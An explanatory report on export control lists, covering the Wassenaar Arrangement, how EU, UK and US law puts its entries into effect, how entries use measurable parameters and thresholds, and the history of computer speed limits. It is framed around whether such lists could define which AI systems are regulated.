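# Can technical control lists define which AI systems are regulated? The Wassenaar method and its limits

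## What are export control lists, and who writes them?

An export control list is a published list of items that nobody may send out of a country without a government licence. Governments use these lists to keep weapons, and the goods and knowledge that help to make them, away from buyers they distrust. The list determines only whether an exporter must apply for a licence. Officials then decide whether to grant one, based on the item, the buyer and the likely purpose.

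Some licences cover one exporter's sales to a single customer, while others cover a range of items going to several customers or countries. The EU's regulation on dual-use exports (reproduced by EUmonitor) also has general authorisations, which any exporter may use for certain destinations if it meets the published conditions. The regulation counts emailing a controlled file to someone outside the EU as an export.

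Military lists cover tanks, ammunition and other goods made for armed forces. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, and can be machines, materials, software or technical information. The preamble to the EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) cites UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which obliges all states to maintain domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Groups of exporting countries write the lists of goods to control, which the resolution does not supply.

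### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the most important export control group for electronics, computers and software. Its 42 participating states agree on what to control, and each then applies the controls under its own laws. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Türkiye, Ukraine, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Israel and Taiwan do not take part.

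The arrangement grew out of a Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which restricted sales of sensitive goods to communist states from 1950. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes CoCom as an organisation of 17 states with no treaty or charter and a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. The end of the Cold War removed the reason for an East-West embargo. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, and the states reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The arrangement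 had 33 founding members, and its new lists took effect from 1 November 1996. Nine more states have joined since, most recently India.

CoCom was directed against named adversaries. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has the vaguer aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, and its members direct it against no particular state. They also promised in the founding document, quoted in a chapter of a WTO book, that the arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions". The lists therefore have to be worded carefully, since most buyers of lasers or machine tools have no military purpose.

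Wassenaar is not a treaty, and NTI notes that it has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other sets of international security agreements and institutions, and summarizes its powers as coordinating policy and sharing good practice. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, by contrast, can send inspectors into member states. Wassenaar members report to one another every six months on arms transfers to destinations outside the group, and on certain dual-use sales to those destinations that they have approved or refused. The group makes all its decisions by consensus, but each government alone decides whether to license a given sale.

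The Wassenaar Arrangement is not legally binding, but its participating states have agreed to apply controls to everything on its lists. They do this through national laws, which bind exporters in dozens of countries. Once a government has written an item into its own law, a company that exports it without a licence commits an offence.

### The two lists

Wassenaar maintains a Munitions List, with 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, and a longer List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies. The dual-use list has nine categories: special materials; materials processing; electronics; computers; telecommunications and information security; sensors and lasers; navigation and avionics; marine; and aerospace and propulsion. Members watch each other's exports more closely for items in two subsets of this list, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List.

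Each category has the same five sections, lettered A to E, which let the list cover both a product and the things needed to make it. Carbon-fibre composites, which are used in airframes and missiles as well as sporting goods, are an example from Category 1.

| Section | What it covers | The case of composites |
|---|---|---|
| A | Systems, equipment and components | Finished composite structures and laminates |
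| B | Test, inspection and production equipment | Machines that wind fibre into those structures |
| C | Materials | The fibres themselves |
| D | Software | Programs for developing, making or running the machines |
| E | Technology | The know-how for producing the structures, machines or fibres |

Each numbered description in a section is called an entry. Entry 1.A.8.c in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), for example, covers detonating cord with an explosive core load greater than 64 grams per metre. The core load is the parameter, the measurable property that the entry names, and 64 grams per metre is the threshold. A cord with 60 grams per metre falls outside the entry, regardless of who makes it or what it is called.

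On these lists, "technology" means only specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) gives examples ranging from blueprints and manuals to formulae, algorithms and source code. Under the general rule, only "required" technology needs a licence. This is the portion of the information that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance or function. For a fibre maker, it would include the recipe for the heating step that raises a fibre's stiffness above the threshold, but not notes on running a factory.

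The members revise the lists once a year, usually in December. The latest edition on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page dates from December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members rewrote entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, among others, in that revision. They also removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which the statement says they no longer consider militarily significant.

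Three other groups of supplier states work in a similar way on weapons of mass destruction. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets, drones, and the parts and know-how for them. The EU's list draws on it and defines a missile as a system able to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that a weapons programme could use. For chemical and biological weapons, the Australia Group covers chemicals, pathogens and the equipment for handling them.

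### How a list becomes law

Exporters deal with a national authority under national or EU law, not with Wassenaar, so courts apply the text of that law rather than the Wassenaar lists.

The EU merges the regimes' lists into a single document, Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, and adds a Category 0 for nuclear items. Wassenaar's entry numbers remain recognisable in the annex, where 1.E.2.e appears as 1E002.e. The European Commission may replace the annex through a delegated regulation, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within a set period, normally two months. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the annex with a 251-page text that applies directly in all 27 member states.

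The EU takes most of a year to adopt the regimes' changes. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists Wassenaar's control list of 5 December 2024 among the sources for the 2025 update, which came into force on 15 November 2025. The next round took about as long. The Commission announced in September 2026 that it was adding the regimes' 2025 decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new annex took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from the customs-software firm AEB.

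Annex I now includes controls beyond those the regimes agree on. The 2025 update also covered risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity but which EU member states had endorsed, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The 2026 update added more such items.

Britain's consolidated list gathers several laws into one guide, chiefly the Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use regulation that the country kept when it left the EU. A code letter beneath an entry shows its source: W for Wassenaar, M for the missile regime, A for the Australia Group. The guide has no legal force, and the UK government warns exporters to take their own legal advice.

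The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the American counterpart, the Commerce Control List. Each entry lists one or more reasons for control. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived department page, explains that items from Wassenaar's dual-use list appear there for "national security" reasons. The Commerce list also includes items that the United States controls on its own, and the State Department keeps a separate list for arms.

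States outside the arrangement write lists too. China's Ministry of Commerce released the 2025 version of its dual-use list on 31 December 2024, with each item matched to a customs code, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Publishes List of Items Requiring Import, Export Licenses* (2025).

### End-use controls and exemptions

No list can cover everything a weapons programme might buy, so most governments also have end-use controls, or catch-alls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item depending on who will use it or for what. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains that in the EU, an unlisted item needs authorisation if the buyer intends it even partly for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The British version, in the retained text of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), applies once the Secretary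 of State has told the exporter that the goods are or may be meant for such a purpose.

List-based and end-use controls require different knowledge. A manufacturer can use a data sheet and a measuring instrument to check a product against a list before it has a customer. An end-use control can apply to an ordinary pump or desktop computer, but only if someone knows or suspects how the buyer plans to use it.

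The lists exempt some information from control. Technology and software "in the public domain" need no licence, and the lists define that phrase as material made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyrighted material can meet this definition, although in everyday legal usage it would not be in the public domain. Material that meets the definition is exempt however dangerous it is. A second exemption covers basic scientific research, meaning experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. This exemption applies only to technology, not to software or equipment. A third covers the minimum information needed for a patent application.

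Software also needs no licence if shops sell it to anyone from stock and users can install it without much help from the supplier. This retail exemption does not cover encryption or other information-security software, though such software can still qualify as public domain.

### AI models and the question of the label

An AI model is a mathematical procedure that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. An AI system is one or more models together with the ordinary software and equipment around them. A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers stored in a file, often many billions of them. A computer sets the weights through training, in which it runs the model on many examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs by some chosen measure.

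Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process uses, as distinct from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and trains a model for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. A machine ten times slower would take about four months to perform the same number. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People can then copy the file, run the model on their own computers and train it further.

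"Artificial intelligence" has no such settled meaning. People have used the term for chess programs, hand-written rules that diagnose diseases, spam filters and systems that write software, and they tend to stop using it for techniques that have become routine. A law that applies to "AI" has to define the term, and that definition determines what the law covers. Control lists mostly avoid such labels. None of Wassenaar's nine categories is called "artificial intelligence", and the table of acronyms at the front of the EU's 2025 list does not include AI.

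A regulator could try to specify which AI systems a rule covers the way these lists specify detonating cord, by publishing properties and functions that anyone can check, without using the word "AI". Such a list could be over-inclusive, catching systems that do not raise the concern behind the rule, or under-inclusive, missing systems that do. A statute that uses the word "AI" can fail in both ways too, so the useful comparison is between the errors of a list and those of a definition.

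## How does a list entry identify an item without naming a technology?

The first international control lists called goods by their ordinary names. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on interviews with negotiators and on unpublished documents, reproduces one that a naval conference in London drew up in 1909. It listed goods that a state at war could seize at sea if they were bound for enemy forces, among them foodstuffs, barbed wire, horseshoes and field glasses. A horseshoe was easy to recognise, but it was hard to find out whether an army would use it, and that depended on where the ship was going. During the two world wars, governments moved more and more goods out of the "free" class. By 1945 that class was empty, so the list no longer distinguished some goods from others.

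### From labels to parameters

CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, also began with labels. It kept its lists secret, so Evans followed the changes through Britain's published national lists, which were nearly identical. In 1954 the whole entry for computers was "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines." By 1976 it filled three double-column pages, with another page and a half for electronic components.

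The entry for components came to describe a combination of characteristics rather than a set of things, and it covered any product with that combination. It had seven lines in 1960. By 1972 it set a threshold for a parameter, covering, among other things, assemblies with more than 75 parts per cubic inch. By 1976 it covered all "microcircuits" except those in a set of nested exemptions. To find out whether a particular chip needed a licence, an exporter might have to check whether it was sealed in a certain kind of case, whether it could withstand radiation, and whether it was an amplifier with five further characteristics. Evans concludes that nobody could count the technologies this entry controlled.

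Entries grew longer partly for political reasons. The United States often wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, but the European members had more trade to lose and wanted to control only what contributed directly to military power. After 1958 the Europeans succeeded in narrowing many entries, and a narrow entry takes more words than a broad one. An entry covering all computers needs one word, but an entry that covers only fast computers and exempts those built into medical equipment needs a paragraph. The list grew from 9 pages in 1960 to 25 in 1966, even though new editions were usually announced as reductions in the embargo.

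By 1990 the entries for electronics and computers ran to 56 pages, while those in another group took up less than one. The members discarded the list and wrote a new one from scratch, and any state that wanted an item on it had to justify including it. That revision produced the category structure that Wassenaar took over.

### The parts of an entry

The states that founded Wassenaar drew up guidelines for drafting entries in 1996, and the members revised them in 2007–08. Evans reproduces the first version and quotes from the second. An entry can have five parts:

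- The opening line, or "chapeau" (French for hat), gives the broad type of item.
- Sub-entries give the characteristics that bring an item of that type under control.
- Notes exclude certain items or clarify the scope. They may not widen it.
- Technical notes define terms and fix methods of measurement.
- An "N.B." sends the reader to a related entry.

The 1996 guidelines treat these parts as a series of checks. If the opening line does not cover an item, the entry does not apply. If the line does cover the item, the exporter compares it with the listed characteristics and then with the exceptions.

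Most of these parts appear in an entry for sonars that detect divers, in an edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* from 2014 or later.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening line | Active sonars that are specially designed or modified to find people in the water and classify them automatically, "having all of the following" |
| Sub-entry 1 | A detection range of more than 530 metres |
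| Sub-entry 2 | A position error of less than 15 metres at a range of 530 metres |
| Sub-entry 3 | A transmitted pulse with a bandwidth of more than 3 kilohertz |
| Note | If the range differs between environments, the greatest range counts |
| N.B. | For versions specially designed or modified for military use, see the Munitions List |

This entry does not cover a sonar with a range of 600 metres, an error of 10 metres and a bandwidth of 2 kilohertz, because all three conditions must hold and this sonar fails one. The entry does not specify how the device tells a diver from a seal, so it would still apply if a manufacturer switched to a classification method that nobody had thought of when the members wrote the entry. The drafters still used a broad and stable label, "active sonars", and added a function and three numbers to single out the sonars that concerned them.

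An entry can cover items that meet "all" of its listed conditions or "any" of them. Adding a condition narrows the first kind of entry and widens the second. The entry for hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, covers those "having any of the following" and lists six alternatives. Some concern materials, such as sensing elements made of optical fibre, others concern depth, and one concerns sensitivity.

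A threshold is of little use unless two laboratories that test the same device get the same result. For hydrophone sensitivity, a technical note therefore supplies a formula:

sensitivity in decibels = 20 × log<sub>10</sub>(V ÷ 1 volt)

Here V is the root-mean-square average of the output voltage when the sensor sits in a flat sound wave with a pressure of one micropascal. A hydrophone that produces 10<sup>−8</sup> volts scores −160 decibels, and one that produces 10<sup>−9</sup> volts scores −180. The entry covers any hydrophone that scores above −180 decibels. The note also requires the tester to leave out any pre-amplifier, which would raise the voltage and the score.

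Some parameters combine several measurements. For sonars that map the seabed to either side of a vessel, the list uses an "area coverage rate", which is twice the sonar's range multiplied by its maximum operating speed at that range. The threshold is 570 square metres per second, so a sonar that reaches 150 metres to each side at 2 metres per second exceeds it, with a rate of 600. The exporter has to calculate the rate at the longest range at which the sonar still resolves detail finer than 15 centimetres along its track, so a manufacturer cannot combine the coverage from one setting with the resolution from another. The rate is a better measure of how quickly a navy could search a harbour floor than range or speed alone.

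The guidelines also contain many small rules against ambiguity. Drafters should use metric units, put defined terms in quotation marks, and avoid lists of examples introduced by "e.g.", because examples leave the limits of a category unclear. But one of the leaders of the 2007–08 revision told Evans how hard it was to find a passage anywhere in the lists that followed the guidelines perfectly. According to the revised guidelines, drafters also cannot always produce neat combinations of parameters, "especially where technology or software is concerned". AI models are software, so they belong to the part of the list where the drafters expected the method to work least well.

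### What qualifies for the list

An item must first matter militarily. Under the selection criteria in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), controlled dual-use items are those that are "major or key elements" for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The members then consider four further points:

1. whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement;
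2. whether governments can effectively control its export;
3. whether drafters can make "a clear and objective specification of the item";
4. whether another export control group already controls it.

Under the third criterion, it counts against listing an item if nobody can describe it clearly enough for exporters to recognise, however great its military importance. The criteria are not weighted, though, so a poor specification does not automatically keep an item off the list. According to the revised guidelines, as Evans quotes them, a good specification uses parameters "known by industry", together with thresholds or technical characteristics. Ideally, a manufacturer should be able to classify a product from figures it already measures for its customers.

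The guidelines also discourage "subjective controls", which treat the same item differently depending on its use. Their example comes from the dual-use list itself, where a note to an entry on microprocessors exempted circuits for civil cars and trains. Under such a note, two identical chips can have different legal status, and examining the chips doesn't show which status applies to each. The 1909 list had this problem throughout. Wassenaar members deal with purpose mainly through end-use controls, which they committed to in a 2003 statement and keep separate from the list.

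### The fibre-laser proposal of 2007

To change an entry, a member state submits a form with thirteen sections, including the current text, the proposed text, a technical justification and an answer to each selection criterion. Evans reproduces a 2007 form titled "Fibre Lasers", with the country's name removed. A fibre laser generates its beam inside a thin glass fibre. Evans points out that the term "fibre laser" did not appear on the list.

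The proposal concerned lasers with wavelengths between 975 and 1,150 nanometres, just beyond visible red. The entry at the time controlled lasers in this band that emit a continuous, tightly focusable beam if their output exceeded 150 watts, or if it exceeded 100 watts and they turned more than 12% of the electricity they drew into light.

By late 2006 a new kind of fibre laser had come on the market. It was small, it was efficient enough to run on batteries, and it had a very narrow bandwidth, meaning that its light was almost all of one frequency. The frequency of such light is easy to double, which turns invisible infrared into visible green. The proposing state argued that soldiers could carry these lasers as weapons to dazzle people at distances of hundreds of metres or more. Many would have been well below 100 watts.

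The proposal added bandwidth as a parameter instead of listing "fibre lasers" by name, as an older style of list would have done. The power threshold would fall from 100 watts to 5 for efficient lasers with a bandwidth of 100 megahertz or less, and stay at 100 watts for those with a wider bandwidth.

Three hypothetical lasers that all meet the efficiency test illustrate the change. A 10-watt fibre laser with a narrow bandwidth needed no licence under the old text but would need one under the new text. A 50-watt fibre laser with a wide bandwidth would still need no licence. A 10-watt laser with the same narrow bandwidth, but built on some other principle, would need a licence. Unlike the label "fibre laser", the new wording would leave out fibre lasers that did not raise the concern and include other lasers that did.

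Parameters can cover designs that the drafters did not foresee, but only when the danger shows up in a property they chose to measure. According to the form, the members had recently moved lasers from a technology-based to a parameter-based system, and now had to control any new technology of military value through the laser's parameters. The existing numbers did not separate the new product from harmless ones, so someone had to notice it, work out which property made it dangerous, and propose another number.

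### How the limit for thermal cameras became 9 hertz

Entries that look like engineering decisions can also result from bargaining. Evans's account of the 2004 negotiations on thermal cameras, which form images from heat, relies on interviews with officials and industry advisers conducted two to four years later.

The dual-use list controlled focal plane arrays, the grids of tiny detectors behind a camera's lens, but a note exempted detectors made of silicon. A British industry adviser thought the note was probably meant for ordinary silicon light detectors. Companies then learned to make heat detectors from amorphous silicon, a form of the material without a regular crystal structure, and claimed the exemption. These detectors improved until they performed as well as controlled ones made of other materials, so being made of silicon was no longer a sign of poor performance.

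France proposed in 2002 to delete the note. The American delegation blocked the proposal because, an American source told Evans, the delegation did not understand it. In 2003 Sweden proposed to remove controls on cameras for civil uses such as firefighting. The Americans objected that a buyer could easily turn a firefighter's camera into a rifle sight. In 2004 the United States proposed its own way to close the silicon gap, and the members negotiated both proposals together. Several delegations feared that the American text would also control night-vision systems for cars and the simple sensors that count shoppers at supermarket doors.

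Most negotiators thought detector performance was the best basis for the limit. They considered the number of detector elements, but could not agree whether to set the limit at a grid of 16 by 16, 32 by 32 or 100 by 100. They also considered detectivity, a measure of how faint a signal a detector can pick out from its own noise, but could not agree on a value or even, the British adviser recalled, on how to measure it. Engineers had a better measure, the smallest temperature difference that a thermal imager can register, but it applies only to an array with a lens in front of it, not to a bare array shipped as a component.

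The negotiators therefore fell back on frame rate, the number of images per second, as one basis for exempting finished cameras. Ordinary video runs at about 30 hertz. At 15 to 17 hertz, an American official said, the picture looks like a jumpy film from the 1920s. The Defense Department wanted exempt cameras to show only still pictures, so that nobody could use one to watch a person throw a grenade. It asked for a limit of 5 hertz, while others wanted 30. The American side eventually went up to 8, another state still disagreed, and they settled on 9. The British adviser recalled that his company's imagers ran at 8 hertz, so he had told his delegation that it could not accept a lower limit.

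The limit has some connection to military use. A soldier can follow a moving target with a 30-hertz camera but barely can with a 9-hertz one. Still, nothing about combat makes 9 hertz a better cutoff than 8 or 10, and Evans calls the scientific basis for the figure tenuous. Frame rate also doesn't measure how sharp or sensitive a camera is. The members had replaced the property they cared about with one they could all measure, so a slow camera with an excellent detector could be exempt.

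The final text removed the silicon exemption and added several others. The notes to the camera entry grew from 12 lines to 63. Some of the new exemptions depended on technical features, such as the lack of any means of displaying an image. Another exempted cameras for installation in civilian passenger cars, which made purpose a criterion again despite the general preference for objective parameters. The dispute over this entry was unusually bitter. In a typical year the members dealt with about 60 proposals and agreed on some quickly.

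### The Munitions List and "specially designed"

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) forms a single text with the dual-use list but, unlike that list, identifies most items by naming types of equipment, many of them limited to versions specially designed for military use. The revised drafting guidelines allow this difference on the ground that military goods require "less specificity". Evans explains that once the states agree that an item was made for war, they don't need to argue about its other properties.

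The British military list, which follows Wassenaar's, identifies some items by the use they were designed or modified for. One entry covers launchers for smoke canisters, gas canisters and pyrotechnics "when specially designed or modified for military use", with no range, weight or rate of fire given. A note to the same group of entries exempts smooth-bore weapons specially designed for slaughtering animals, for seismic testing or for firing industrial projectiles. The list does use some numbers, such as calibres of 12.7 and 20 millimetres to group weapons and manufacturing dates to exempt antique guns, but none of these determines whether a launcher is military.

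"Specially designed" also appears on the dual-use list, often in the phrase "and specially designed components therefor", which extends an entry from a product to its parts. Under Wassenaar's 1996 guidelines, an object is "specially designed for" a particular purpose if its design includes particular features to achieve that purpose, typically after extensive research and development. The guidelines contrast this with "designed for", which describes a general design. The members used these guidelines but, according to Evans, never formally adopted them. The British military schedule defines "laser", "robot" and "airship" but not "specially designed".

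States apply the term "specially designed" in different ways. It can depend on what the designer set out to make, or on whether the item has the features that give a controlled product its performance. These two readings can lead to opposite results. If a company develops a bracket for a fighter aircraft and it turns out to be no different from one in any hardware shop, the bracket is specially designed on the first reading but hardly on the second.

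Evans notes that a test of design purpose fits poorly with the guideline against subjective controls. It is still easier to apply than a test of end use, because specifications, contracts and test reports contain evidence of the designer's purpose, while a buyer may keep their plans secret. The evidence is weakest when makers design a product for no particular purpose and sell it to everyone.

### "Required" technology

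The word "required" limits control of technical information to the part responsible for the controlled performance or function. That performance is often defined by a number, so changing the number changes which information is controlled. If an entry covers hydrophones with a sensitivity better than −180 decibels, the required technology is the information responsible for achieving that sensitivity. This might include the method for bonding the sensing element to its support, but not the instructions for painting the case.

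Someone still has to decide which steps make the difference, and engineers can disagree. A hydrophone's sensitivity may depend on the combination of its material, geometry and assembly process. The UK government's definition adds that different goods may share the same required technology. Under Wassenaar's general rule, this technology stays controlled even when a company uses it in an uncontrolled product. A firm that uses the controlled bonding method in a cheap fish finder may therefore be free to export the fish finder but need a licence to send the method to a factory abroad.

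The word is harder to apply when an entry has no threshold. If a launcher is listed because it was specially designed for military use, an exporter must first judge what made the design military, and then which drawings and instructions were responsible for that.

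## Did limits on the speed of computers and chips track military use?

Export controls on computers are the longest-running test of a numerical threshold. Since the 1980s, governments have decided which computers need an export licence mainly by how fast they calculate. An engineer can use the same computer to simulate a warhead or a car crash, so speed alone is not evidence of a military purpose. A speed limit could still track military use if weapons work needed faster machines than most civilian buyers wanted.

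### From named machines to MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist countries, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments. Factories around the world began making personal computers by the million, and nobody could track where they went. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first models from control.

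A few American and Japanese companies made the fastest computers, and in 1984 the two countries' governments agreed to coordinate export controls on them. The controls covered about ten computers, listed by name, and any new computer that exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition, on numbers in the format that scientists use for very large and very small quantities.

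In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS is the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance, which CoCom had adopted the year before. For each calculating unit in a computer, the exporter works out:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + L ÷ 96)

R is the unit's rate in millions of operations per second, and L is its word length, the number of binary digits (bits) the unit uses to store each number. Longer words allow more precise arithmetic. The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, two-thirds for 32-bit numbers and one-half for 16-bit numbers, so a processor that performs 200 million 64-bit operations per second scores 200 MTOPS. The exporter then combines the scores of all the units. The result depends only on the hardware, not on the programs a customer runs.

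The American limits rose quickly.

| Date announced or adopted | Limit | Sales to which it applied |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers under the US-Japan agreement |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Supercomputers under the US-Japan agreement |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian buyers) | About 50 countries, including China, Russia and India |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS (military), 12,300 (civilian) | Much the same group |
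| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) | Much the same group |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in that group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in that group |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in that group |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | All buyers in that group |

Most of the figures from 1996 to 2000 come from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The last rise in MTOPS appears in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

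The limit rose almost a thousandfold between June 1991 and January 2002, and officials set it largely by looking at the market. In August 2000 they expected ordinary eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. A July 1999 White House fact sheet, archived in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981*, explains an earlier rise. The national security agencies had found "no definitive line" separating levels of computing power by military usefulness, so officials raised the limits to release machines that had become too common to control.

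A 1998 law required the president to report on every potential military use of computers at each new level. Researchers had already identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran at speeds between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. GAO found that the president's report for August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still considered the justification incomplete after the change of measure.

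### How much speed did military work need?

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart tried to derive a limit from military needs. They argued that controlling fast computers makes sense only if some important military problems need such computers, some adversaries are able to work on those problems, and governments can in practice control the machines. These conditions give a limit a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot keep from spreading, and the ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor at which important military work begins. If no such work begins above the floor, a limit has no purpose.

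The researchers interviewed engineers and drew on Defense Department records of about 700 applications. They asked what the least powerful computer that could do the job would be, although the engineers always wanted a faster one. Some of the answers were far below the limits then in force.

| Military work | Speed of the computer used, in MTOPS | Lowest adequate speed, where engineers gave one |
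|---|---|---|
| Design of the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Design of the F-22 fighter | 958 | About 189, but slower and less economical |
| One design for a later strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Military weather forecasts at 45-kilometre resolution | 10,625 | Users considered this speed barely adequate |
| Modelling the noise of submarines in shallow water | 21,125 | 21,125 |

Goodman and colleagues argue that the F-117A had flat facets because they suited the frequencies of the radars it had to avoid. They reject the popular explanation that its designers lacked the computing power to handle curves. The designers did not use the fastest computers of their time. A country that wanted to copy the aircraft would have had more trouble with its composite materials than with the calculations.

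Nuclear weapons, the traditional reason for the controls, were also a weak justification for them. American scientists designed the first bombs with mechanical calculators. Designing later generations of weapons required at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from test explosions. Without those data, even the fastest computer on the market was probably insufficient. Code-breaking no longer justified a limit either, because many slow computers can split the work of testing every possible key, each searching its own share without waiting for the others.

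Speed was also the wrong property to limit for some military work. For most airflow simulations, memory size often mattered more than the processor. In the 1991 Gulf War, much of the American military communications network ran on workstations rated at about 20 to 50 MTOPS. The network performed badly in late 1990 but well by February 1991, after programmers had improved the software without upgrading the hardware.

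Some military work did require computers at the top of the range. One group of research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. An aircraft or submarine has little room or electrical power for a large collection of slow machines, so armed forces needed compact, fast computers for many of these tasks.

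The researchers put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, so a limit of up to about 7,000 could still restrict some military uses. They expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The limit had tracked some military uses, but only while ordinary computers were slower than those uses required.

The government relied on this study when it relaxed the limits in 1996. GAO's audit, *Export Controls* (1998), found that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern could use them. A follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Military applications were plentiful, but it was increasingly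 hard to find one that was extremely important, that an adversary was likely to pursue, and that a control on computers would seriously delay.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limits applied to individual computers, so a buyer could get around them by linking many small computers into a cluster, with each machine working on part of a problem. By 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the president set in August 2000. GAO published photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at a research centre in India, a country to which the limit applied. GAO called the control system ineffective.

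A cluster was still not as capable as a supercomputer with the same score, because its machines had to exchange intermediate results over a network and could spend much of their time waiting. Goodman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 workstations, each rated at roughly 40 MTOPS. The workstations' combined score exceeded the 500 MTOPS of a single-processor Cray supercomputer, but the cluster took four times as long. Adding machines beyond the eighth helped little.

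By 2000 networks had improved, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that commercial clusters could perform up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Running a cluster still took a lot of labour, but skilled labour was cheap in India and China. A limit on individual machines might still have worked for problems that could not be divided among machines.

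A buyer could also increase a computer's speed after delivery. A company could ship a machine that had four processor slots with only one processor, so that its score was below the limit, and the buyer could get the other three separately. GAO described a proposal to score such a machine as if all its slots were full, but buyers could still have linked complete machines.

The calculated performance score had become unreliable even for single computers. Experts meeting in 1997 found that it could differ from a machine's real performance by a factor of two. The formula relied heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to find a better approach, but the department declined.

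### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement for MTOPS in 2005, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS was replaced because it had come to exaggerate the power of computers built from ordinary processors relative to "vector" supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. Exporters also sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate a score, and even then experts could disagree about it.

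Adjusted peak performance is simpler:

APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

R is the highest rate at which a processor can add and multiply floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, based on the share of peak speed each type typically achieved in practice. The result is in "weighted teraflops". A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero.

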